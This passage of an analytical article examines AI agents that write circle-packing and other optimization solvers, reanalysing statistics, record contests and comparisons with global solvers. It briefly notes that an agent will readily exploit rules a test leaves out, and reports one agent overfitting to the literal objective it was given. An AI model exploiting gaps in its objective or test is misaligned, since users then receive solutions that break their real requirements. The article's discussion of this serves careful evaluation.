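On the paper's logarithmic score, a gap of 1% to the record earns 2 points and a gap of 0.1% earns 3, up to a maximum of 7. The third column below converts each average score back into a typical gap, and the fourth gives the share of pairings that a run with that text would win against a run with no values:

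| Instruction text | Score | Typical gap | Pairings won against "none" | p-value against "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness (try bold changes) | 4.85 | 0.0014% | 80% | 0.010 |
| Transcendence (serve everyone the work reaches) | 4.43 | 0.0037% | 78% | 0.030 |
| Enhancement (beat the standing record) | 4.01 | 0.010% | 56% | 0.470 |
| None | 3.72 | 0.019% | | |
| Placebo (unrelated text) | 3.56 | 0.028% | 37% | 0.667 |
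| Conservation (take small, proven steps) | 3.30 | 0.050% | 38% | 0.214 |

The typical gap for openness is about one thirteenth of the gap with no values, but its packings didn't have noticeably larger sums at every size. At 32 circles, the runs with no values had a slightly higher average sum, 2.936609 against 2.936445. The score gives a lot of weight to the last tiny part of a gap. Going from 0.01% below the record to an exact tie adds three points, as much as going from 10% below to 0.01% below.

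Liang and colleagues calculated the p-values by shuffling the labels on the runs 10,000 times and counting how often the average scores differed by at least as much as in the real data. A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference. But making several comparisons makes at least one small p-value more likely, and the paper doesn't adjust for this. The simplest correction multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. The paper compares five texts against "none", so the p-value for openness rises from 0.010 to 0.05, the usual cutoff for significance, and the one for transcendence rises from 0.030 to 0.15.

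The contrast between openness and conservation is stronger. Its p-value is 0.003, or 0.045 after correction for all 15 pairs of texts. Openness also had the highest average on five of the paper's six tasks, which would be surprising if the text made no difference. The effect is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain because each text had only ten runs.

Single runs varied much more than the averages did. On circle packing, the best and worst of the 60 solvers were 4.7 standard deviations apart. If a team compared one run using openness, the most successful text, with one run using no values at all, it would pick the wrong winner about 20% of the time.

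The most exploratory of Liang's six August loops found the record, but it would have had a one-in-six chance of being the one to find it even if all six had been equally good. The openness result is some indirect evidence that exploration helps, although it comes from changing the instructions, not from letting the agent rewrite its improvement process.

The openness advantage did not add to the cost. A circle-packing run cost $24.00 on average with the openness text and $24.10 with no values. Across the 60 runs, higher spending was only very weakly associated with higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.09, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one).

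### Counting records against an old table

The November paper also counts how many Packomania records the solvers tied or beat. Each entry combines the best packings from all ten runs with that text:

| Instruction text | Even sizes tied | Even sizes beaten | Odd sizes tied | Odd sizes beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 11 of 38 | 24 of 38 | 9 of 37 | 22 of 37 |
| None | 10 of 38 | 10 of 38 | 10 of 37 | 22 of 37 |

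On the unseen even sizes, where each solver had 60 seconds, openness tied or beat 35 records, while the text with no values tied or beat only 20. On the odd sizes, which the agents could work on for hours, the two results were nearly the same. One explanation is that a long search can make up for a weaker solver.

These numbers are not counts of new records, because Liang and colleagues used the table as it stood on 3 August and its entries improved quickly after that. Between 4 and 16 August alone, Packomania's log shows changes at 18 of the 38 even sizes and 21 of the 37 odd sizes, some of them from Liang's own updated solver. A packing that beat the 3 August value could therefore have been well below the record by the time the paper came out. The comparison between texts is still fair, because every run used the same table.

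### What later iterations added

Liang and colleagues scored the solver saved after each of the 15 iterations and plotted the scores as learning curves. They summarized each curve by its average height over the whole run. The openness condition was ahead of the no-values condition by this measure as well as at the end, so its lead didn't appear only in the last iteration.

Averaged over the whole run, Transcendence did about as well as the no-values condition, but its final solvers won 78% of pairings. It must have gained its advantage late in the run, so stopping early would have changed the ranking. Most of the new packing methods appeared in the solvers early, but later iterations could still improve how a solver combined or used them.

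How much the later iterations helped also depended on the model and on what the agent could change. On a programming-contest problem in the same paper, Claude Sonnet's solvers improved over the iterations, while the smaller Claude Haiku's hardly changed. On the game 2048, scores changed little when the agent could only tune a fixed program.

The paper's statistical tests compare instruction texts with each other, not first versions with last ones, and no group of runs spent the same money on fresh starts instead of self-improvement. The November results therefore show that instructions can change what a loop produces, but they don't show how much of the final score required a loop.

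### Spending the same money on fresh starts

The $12 that Cognizant spent on further sessions could have paid for nearly five more first versions at $2.48 each. Single runs vary so much that the best of those might have been better than the one solver the agent kept revising. A fair test would therefore compare the loop with independent first attempts on the same total budget.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with simpler methods on nine mathematical problems, allowing each method $20 per problem. The simplest method asked a Gemini model for many separate programs and kept the best one. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. A second method also showed the model three randomly chosen programs that had run successfully, with their scores, and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six.

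Circle packing was one of the problems where repeated revision helped. For 26 circles, independent programs reached 2.632, the second method reached 2.63590, and ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598. But when Gideoni and colleagues used a better prompt that included an exact routine for computing the largest radii, independent sampling found the same packing as ShinkaEvolve with 1,000 samples. This fits Cognizant's result, since a model that starts with the right method has less to gain from later revisions.

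The prompt affected ShinkaEvolve too. It found its best packing in all three runs with its usual expert hints, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. The same hints made both simple methods worse. A comparison that gave expert hints only to the loop would measure the effect of the hints as well as the effect of the loop.

Independent attempts don't always do this well. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) allowed several methods 64 proposals each for programs that divide a mobile network's capacity. The methods that revised earlier programs kept improving, while prompting alone gained little after its first few attempts.

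*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) argues for matching the amount of text the model processes rather than the number of proposals, because one proposal can cost much more under one method than under another. In Sander's run, iterations cost about $1.24 each in the early phase (excluding one that produced no code) and about $2.53 each in the later one.

The best way to divide a budget can also change with its size. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested three search methods on five tasks, with different numbers of separate runs and iterations. On one task, the method that looked worst with a single run was the best with 40. On another, the most useful number of iterations was well below the usual setting, and the rest of the budget would have been better used on more runs.

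### A procedure for separating the model from the loop

Someone who wants to repeat the August experiment could measure the loop's contribution as follows:

1. **Fix the test in advance.** Choose the practice sizes, the unseen sizes, the score and the budget before running anything. Include some large sizes, where a first solver is likely to fall short.
2. **Run the complete loop at least ten times.** Use the same model, instructions and starting files each time, and save every version.
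3. **Spend the same amount on independent first sessions.** At August prices, a loop costing $14.48 corresponds to five first sessions at $2.48, with about $2 left over. Each session starts from the original files and sees nothing from the others. Pick the best of the five by its practice score, and repeat this ten times.
4. **Test the selected solvers on the unseen sizes.** Give each one the same computing time and the same number of random starts, and check every packing with a separate program.
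5. **Compare whole loops with whole groups of first sessions.** Running one solver 1,000 times measures that solver precisely, but it is still a single result from the loop.

The model would cost about $270 in total for ten loops and ten groups of first sessions. That would probably be enough runs to detect differences as large as the one between openness and no values, but smaller differences would need more.

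If the loops score higher on the unseen sizes, continuing from saved work added something that fresh starts could not. If the two approaches score about the same, the model and picking the best attempt are enough to explain the result. If the loops do better only on the practice sizes, they probably adapted their solvers to those sizes.

The cost of the control can be lower if the sessions are reused. Suppose that 4 of 20 independent first sessions produce a solver that can reach the record. For n sessions with c successes, Gideoni and colleagues use a standard formula for the chance that a random group of k includes at least one success:

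1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With n = 20, c = 4 and k = 5, the chance is about 72%. The loop would have to reach the record in clearly more than 72% of its runs to justify its cost on this measure.

A third group of runs could show which part of the loop helps. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) made this kind of comparison with agents fixing software bugs. In later rounds, some agents learned nothing about the previous attempt, some saw only the earlier code, and some also saw which tests still failed. For circle packing, the third group would inherit the saved solver without its scores or log. If it did as well as the full loop, the benefit would come from having code to build on, and the agent's record of what had worked would add little.

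## Choosing between an agent and a conventional solver

Liang's team could have used existing software instead of asking an agent to write a program. General-purpose packages such as Gurobi, FICO Xpress and SCIP accept almost any problem that a user can write as equations and inequalities. Other programs, such as the one Specht wrote for packing circles, handle a single problem. In the summer of 2026, people using agents, general-purpose packages and hand-written programs competed for entries in the same table.

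### The contest of July and August 2026

Specht's program held the 26-circle record for only five days. On 1 August, after a tip from Everett Dutton of Gurobi Optimization, Packomania credited the record to Haowei Lin, who had already published a packing with the same sum. Lin also took the records for five other sizes.

Liang and colleagues attribute Lin's 26-circle packing to an AI agent called Hyra. 0dev's *Tencent Releases Hyra-1.0, a Research Agent Capable of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes Hyra as the first research agent from Hunyuan, Tencent's AI group. Hyra doesn't appear in Specht's log, so it may not have found all six of Lin's records. At 26 circles, though, an agent and a hand-written program reached the same sum within about two weeks, apparently independently.

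Specht's program beat seven of the 26 packings in Dutton's first batch on the day Dutton sent them, and Dutton regained six of those records the next day. On 4 August, Dutton sent another 31 improvements, 14 of which replaced packings from the first batch that had been records for three days. Dutton sent three more on 6 August, and Specht responded with three.

Liang's 21 records went into the table on 11 August. They came from the sweep of sizes 2 to 93, in which Cognizant's updated solver also tied 45 records and fell short of 26. They beat the previous records by 0.000023 to 0.0026. An overlap allowance of 10⁻⁶ could add more than the smallest of these margins to a packing of 50 circles, so these records also need the strict check.

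Of the 21 packings that Liang beat, 17 were Dutton's and three were Specht's, all at most ten days old. The other, for 72 circles, hadn't changed since the table came back online. Because most of the sweep's wins were over recent work by active competitors, they test the solver better than wins over neglected entries would.

By 16 August, the entries from N = 2 to 100 belonged to seven people:

| Holder | Entries | Method |
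|---|---|---|
| Cantrell | 39 | probably commercial optimization software |
| Dutton | 25 | not stated |
| Liang | 22 | solvers written by a Claude-based agent |
| Lin | 6 | Hyra, at least for N = 26 |
| Specht | 5 | a hand-written program |
| Pokutta | 1 | global solver |
| Byron Tasseff | 1 | not stated |

All 21 of Liang's new records were still in the table, along with the one at 27, but they had been added only five days earlier. The log has no entries from Dutton, the main rival, after 6 August, so Dutton may not have tried to beat them. Cognizant expected some of the 21 to be beaten soon. The table's 13 November version would show how many have been.

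Packomania's only reference for Dutton's packings is "private communication", which doesn't identify the method. Dutton works for the company that makes Gurobi, so Gurobi is an obvious guess, but a special-purpose program could have produced the same packings. Liang's 17 wins over Dutton therefore can't count as wins over a global solver. The log doesn't include the competitors' computing times either, and Cognizant gave its solver more time for this sweep than for the first experiment. The contest shows that an agent-written program can compete with the best packings submitted that month, but not which method is better.

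### How a global solver proves a limit

The agent's program produces only packings, while a global solver also produces a limit that no packing can exceed. The difference between this limit and the best packing found so far is the *gap*, which is the most that the packing could still improve.

Two circles are enough to show how this works. Let s be the sum of their radii, u the horizontal distance between their centers and v the vertical distance. Each center must be at least its own radius from the walls, so neither u nor v can exceed 1 − s. The circles don't overlap as long as

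s² ≤ u² + v².

The squares on the right make the problem nonconvex, so the solver replaces each one with a straight line that is never below it. When u is between 0 and 1, u² is at most u, so every valid pair of circles also satisfies s² ≤ u + v. Combining this with the wall limits gives s² ≤ 2(1 − s), so s ≤ 0.732. The simpler condition allows every valid packing (and some invalid ones), so this upper limit also holds for the original problem.

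The solver then splits the problem into cases. Suppose it divides the ranges of u and v at 1/2, which gives four cases. In three of them, at least one distance is at least 1/2, so the wall limit gives s ≤ 1/2. The solver already has a packing with a total of 0.586, so it can discard those three. In the fourth, both distances are at most 1/2, so u² is at most u/2, and this closer line lowers the limit to 0.618. Splitting this case in the same way again leaves one case, with a limit of 0.596.

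This method is called *spatial branch-and-bound*. It stops when the limit and the best packing agree to within a chosen tolerance, and the packing is then optimal. (For two circles, a person can finish the proof in one line. Putting 1 − s in place of both u and v gives s² ≤ 2(1 − s)², so s ≤ 2 − √2 ≈ 0.586.)

With 27 circles, the number of cases grows enormously. The solver may also have to rule out the same arrangement under many of the roughly 10²⁸ ways to number the circles. One remedy is to require that the circles be numbered from left to right. Berthold and colleagues tried this kind of rule when packing polygons, and the typical result got about 2% worse. They suspect that the rule hinders the solver's search for good packings.

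### What the unmodified solvers achieved

In January 2026, Berthold and colleagues reached 2.93957 for 32 circles using the unmodified solvers FICO Xpress and SCIP. With a rectangular container, the same model also raised the best value for 26 circles from 2.638 to 2.63930. The January paper omits the upper bounds for lack of space, although it describes them as a key difference between solvers and improvised search programs.

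In the longer paper from May, a typical run spent up to 5,000 seconds on local optimization from random starting points, then up to 10,000 seconds on global solving. For the best results, Berthold and colleagues combined five solver setups, which would take about 21 hours on one processor core if each used its full time limit.

The solvers found decent packings quickly. Across 32 square-packing problems with a known reference value, the global phase typically took 3.1 seconds to come within 1% of it. But that time excludes the random-start phase that preceded the Xpress runs, and 1% is more than 40 times the margin by which Liang beat Cantrell. Matching a record is likely to take much longer.

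The random-start phase also makes the two approaches more similar than they look. Berthold and colleagues found that starting with random layouts often worked better than relying on the global search alone. Cognizant's solver likewise tries many random layouts and keeps the best. The global solver mainly adds the upper limit.

For circle packing, that limit is still weak. At 32 circles it is the area bound, which leaves a gap of 8.57%. The team's polygon results suggest that more solving time wouldn't have helped much. The solvers proved optimality for one or two polygons and for several cases with up to five, but from six onward the limit generally stayed at the area bound. At 32 circles, Agarwal's geometric argument has so far given a tighter limit than branch-and-bound.

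The authors have a stake in the comparison, though anyone can check their packings. Two authors work for FICO, which sells Xpress, and the other three work at the Zuse Institute Berlin, which develops SCIP. The institute presented the team's first results, which came weeks after AlphaEvolve's, as proof that established methods still matter in the age of generative AI.

### Whether the discovery needs a language model

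Packomania cites an April 2026 post for the 32-circle record, titled *Not every discovery needs an LLM* and written by Sebastian Pokutta, one of the five authors. The May paper makes the case in detail. People supply a short mathematical model, which readers can inspect, and the solver does the searching. The solver needs no training and reports how far its answer could be from the best one.

A solver's model is also easy to change. Switching from a square to a rectangle takes one extra variable and one extra constraint, as Timo Berthold and Imre Pólik of FICO point out in *What GenAI Taught Us About the Future of Global Optimization* (2026), an article published by INFORMS, the professional society for operations research. A program written for squares may need major changes to handle rectangles. The team used the same approach to pack equal circles into the smallest possible ellipse, and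 improved two records that had stood for almost twenty years or more. A simple run found the solutions within a minute.

The evidence conclusively supports the narrow point in Pokutta's title. A solver with no language model set the 32-circle record, and Specht's program reached the 26-circle record.

The case for agents is that they can choose the optimization method themselves, as Cognizant's did, so the user doesn't need to know which one to use. Terence Tao, who worked on the larger follow-up to Novikov and colleagues, wrote in November 2025 that AlphaEvolve often does about as well as an expert user of traditional optimization software. Many people with an optimization problem have no such expert.

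The expertise needed to use a global solver depends on the problem. Berthold and colleagues say the circle model needs none, since it only restates the rules. The polygon model takes some background in optimization, and the ellipse model depends on a theorem about quadratic functions that few users would think of. Small modeling choices can also matter. In tests on 750 polygon problems, the solvers found a solution to 734 when the model included an extra constraint on the distance between centers, and to 416 without it. The constraint is logically redundant, so a beginner would have no reason to include it.

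A language model could also write the optimization model for the solver. Berthold and Pólik describe a case where an AI system attempting one of AlphaEvolve's problems ended up writing such a model and passing it to HiGHS, an open-source solver. They suggest giving AI systems the relevant literature so that the systems can add inequalities that tighten the upper limit. With an agent that works this way, the user doesn't need an expert and still gets a limit from established software, but has to check that the optimization model describes the right problem.

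### Results at 26 and 32 circles

Most of the groups have published a result for at least one of AlphaEvolve's two sizes:

| Method | 26 circles | 32 circles |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, first version | 2.635862756 | 2.937944526 |
| *ShinkaEvolve* | 2.635982839 | |
| Hyra | 2.635983085 | |
| Xpress and SCIP | | 2.93957 |
| Cognizant's agents, best run | 2.635983085 | 2.939572771 |
| Cognizant's agents, average of ten runs | 2.633917643 | 2.936445454 |
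| Packomania record, August 2026 | 2.635983085 | 2.939572771 |

The Cognizant rows are from runs in the November paper that used the openness instructions. At both sizes, the best run tied the record, but the average run fell below AlphaEvolve's first attempt, so a team that paid for a single run would probably have been disappointed.

The runs also had different tasks. AlphaEvolve, *ShinkaEvolve*, Hyra and the global solvers worked on each size separately. Cognizant's agents had never practiced on 26 or 32 circles, and the programs they produced had 60 seconds for each. Matching a record under those conditions is harder than in a dedicated search. It is also closer to what a business would need, a program that handles new cases quickly.

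### From packing to routing and scheduling

Cognizant argues that its result has immediate practical use because delivery routing, chip and circuit board layout, warehouse slotting, and staff or machine scheduling have the same structure as circle packing. In each, the goal is to maximize a value without breaking fixed rules. This is true of nearly every optimization problem, including ones that need completely different methods. Cognizant's post doesn't include a test on any of the problems it lists.

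Part of the packing method has a counterpart in factory scheduling. Once the circles' centers are fixed, the best radii are easy to compute, as are the earliest possible start times once the order of jobs on each machine is fixed. But searching for good centers is different from searching for a good job order. The agent can move a center slightly and check whether the total of the radii improves, whereas a job order changes only in discrete steps, such as swapping two jobs. The agent would therefore need a new search method for scheduling, and the packing result doesn't show that it would find a good one.

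Real problems also have unwritten rules. Berthold and colleagues mention grouping, balance, stability and items that can't go together as common additions to industrial packing. Liang's agent had a complete and correct test from the start. A company would first have to build one, and an agent will readily find a solution that breaks any rule the test leaves out.

The best evidence for transfer in Cognizant's own work comes from a different task in the November paper, a programming contest problem. The program has two seconds of computing time per case to draw a polygon of limited perimeter around as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible. Liang and colleagues tested the agents' programs on the contest's 150 private cases. With the openness instructions, the average score was 571,927, compared with 566,997 for the contest winner. A run cost about $31. With no values in the instructions,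 the average was 550,220, below the winner's score.

This task resembles routing or layout much more than a record hunt does, because the program has to give good answers to new cases under a tight time limit. The same loop did less well on the sliding-tile game 2048, where its best average was 132,455 points. Specially trained neural networks have scored more than 600,000, in some cases with far more computing time per move. The approach carries over to some problems, but an outsider can't easily predict which ones.

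DeepMind has gone further with deployment, writing in May 2026 that algorithms found with Novikov and colleagues' system were running across critical parts of Google's infrastructure. This supports Cognizant's general argument that agent-written optimizers can be useful in industry, but Google has engineers who can build good tests and measure the results, and a smaller company may not.

### Agents on open benchmark problems

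Many industrial problems are *mixed-integer*, meaning some unknowns must be whole numbers, such as how many trucks to send or whether to open a warehouse. Researchers test software for the linear kind on MIPLIB, a public collection of problems. Two reports from autumn 2026 give very different impressions of how well language models handle these problems.

In September, Sander tried Discovery Loop on MIPLIB, and 75% of the attempts to generate code failed. On circle packing, only one attempt in 14 produced no code. Sander concludes that the method is sensitive to the complexity of the problem.

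In *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, Rybin (November 2026) describes giving open problems from several public collections to a single agent running OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Ten came from MIPLIB, and nine years of work on commercial solvers and other algorithms had failed to find or prove their best solutions. The agent outperformed existing software and took about 30 minutes per problem on average. It also fully solved ten open problems of another type, semidefinite programs, and handled problems with millions of variables.

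Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (2026) reports that the agent proved optimality for three open MIPLIB problems in 11 to 34 minutes. Conventional software had taken 11 hours to find the solution to one of them in 2019, and the agent proved in 20 minutes that no better solution exists.

According to Rybin, Anthropic had reported similar MIPLIB results about two weeks earlier, using 300 agents running Claude Fable 5.2. Rybin argues that one agent and a short time limit are enough.

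Sander's test and Rybin's used different setups as well as different models. Discovery Loop requires the model to write a complete program in one reply without running it first, so a single mistake can ruin the attempt. Rybin's agent could search the internet and use open-source solvers for parts of a problem, and it was told to design a specialized algorithm for the one problem it was given. Some of the improvement probably comes from these conditions, but the two reports don't show how much.

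Rybin chose open problems, which existing software had already struggled with. This makes the agent's success more impressive, but the selection excludes the many everyday problems that a commercial solver finishes in seconds, where an agent would only add cost. For a few of the chosen problems, the literature already contained an optimal solution that the benchmark sites didn't list.

One of Rybin's experiments is a warning for anyone with an industrial problem. The agent had to minimize the training error of an image-recognition network, plus a penalty for large weights. It made good progress on that objective and reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but only 70% on new images, compared with 85% for ordinary training. The agent had optimized the formula it was given, but that formula didn't measure accuracy on new images, which is what a user would want.

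### Matching the tool to the problem

An agent works best when solutions can be checked quickly and exactly, because it tests its program many times. A check that takes milliseconds is ideal, while one that requires a week of warehouse operations is far too slow. If a company has a reliable simulator that scores plans, an agent can use it directly. A global solver needs every rule written as an equation or inequality before it can compute a limit on the best possible score.

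A global solver is the better choice when you need proof of how good a solution is and the problem is small or well understood. If a solver proves that a delivery plan is within 1% of the best possible cost, the company knows that further searching can save at most 1% and may decide to stop. For 27 circles, an upper limit 9% above the record is too loose to help with that decision.

Rybin's results show that agents can also produce proofs, which changes this choice for difficult problems. But proofs take more work to check than a packing, which is easy to test without knowing where it came from. Berthold and Pólik warn in the INFORMS article that verifying a limit means examining the model or code behind it. Many users have already tested an established solver's code. Someone using an agent's custom program should ask for a proof that a separate checker can verify step by step, as Agarwal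 did for the 26-circle packing.

The simplest global models scale poorly because each pair of circles needs its own constraint, and 1,000 circles form 499,500 pairs. A specialized program can ignore pairs that are far apart. Berthold and colleagues describe ways to do something similar in a global solver, such as adding a constraint only after a trial solution violates it, but this takes more skill than writing the basic model.

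An agent can be worth its cost if the program it writes will be used repeatedly, but a solver is simpler for a single packing. Running all five of Berthold's setups to their full time limits on the 38 even sizes from 26 to 100 would take about 33 days on one core. One of Cognizant's November runs cost about $24 and took up to seven and a half hours. The finished program then took 38 minutes to cover all 38 sizes. Since the average program fell well short of the best, a careful team would pay for several runs and keep the program with the highest practice score.

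Frequent rule changes are a weaker reason to choose a conventional solver than they used to be. Editing a model is still quicker than rewriting a program, as Berthold and Pólik argue, but they were thinking of people doing the rewriting. An agent wrote the first version of Cognizant's solver for $2.48.

The 27-circle problem would be a good place to combine the tools. A global solver could start from Liang's packing and look for a better one nearby. An agent like the one Rybin used could read Agarwal's proof and try to lower the upper limit of 2.7918.
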